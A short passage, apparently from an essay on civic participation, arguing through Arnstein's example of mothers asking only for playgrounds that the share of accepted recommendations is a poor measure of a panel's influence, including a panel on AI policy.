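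The share of recommendations that officials accept is a poor measure by itself. Arnstein noted that poor mothers asked for safe playgrounds in survey after survey. They did not know their other options, and assumed that they might get something if they made a small request. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Officials could likewise accept every recommendation from a panel on AI because the panel had learned to make only small requests.
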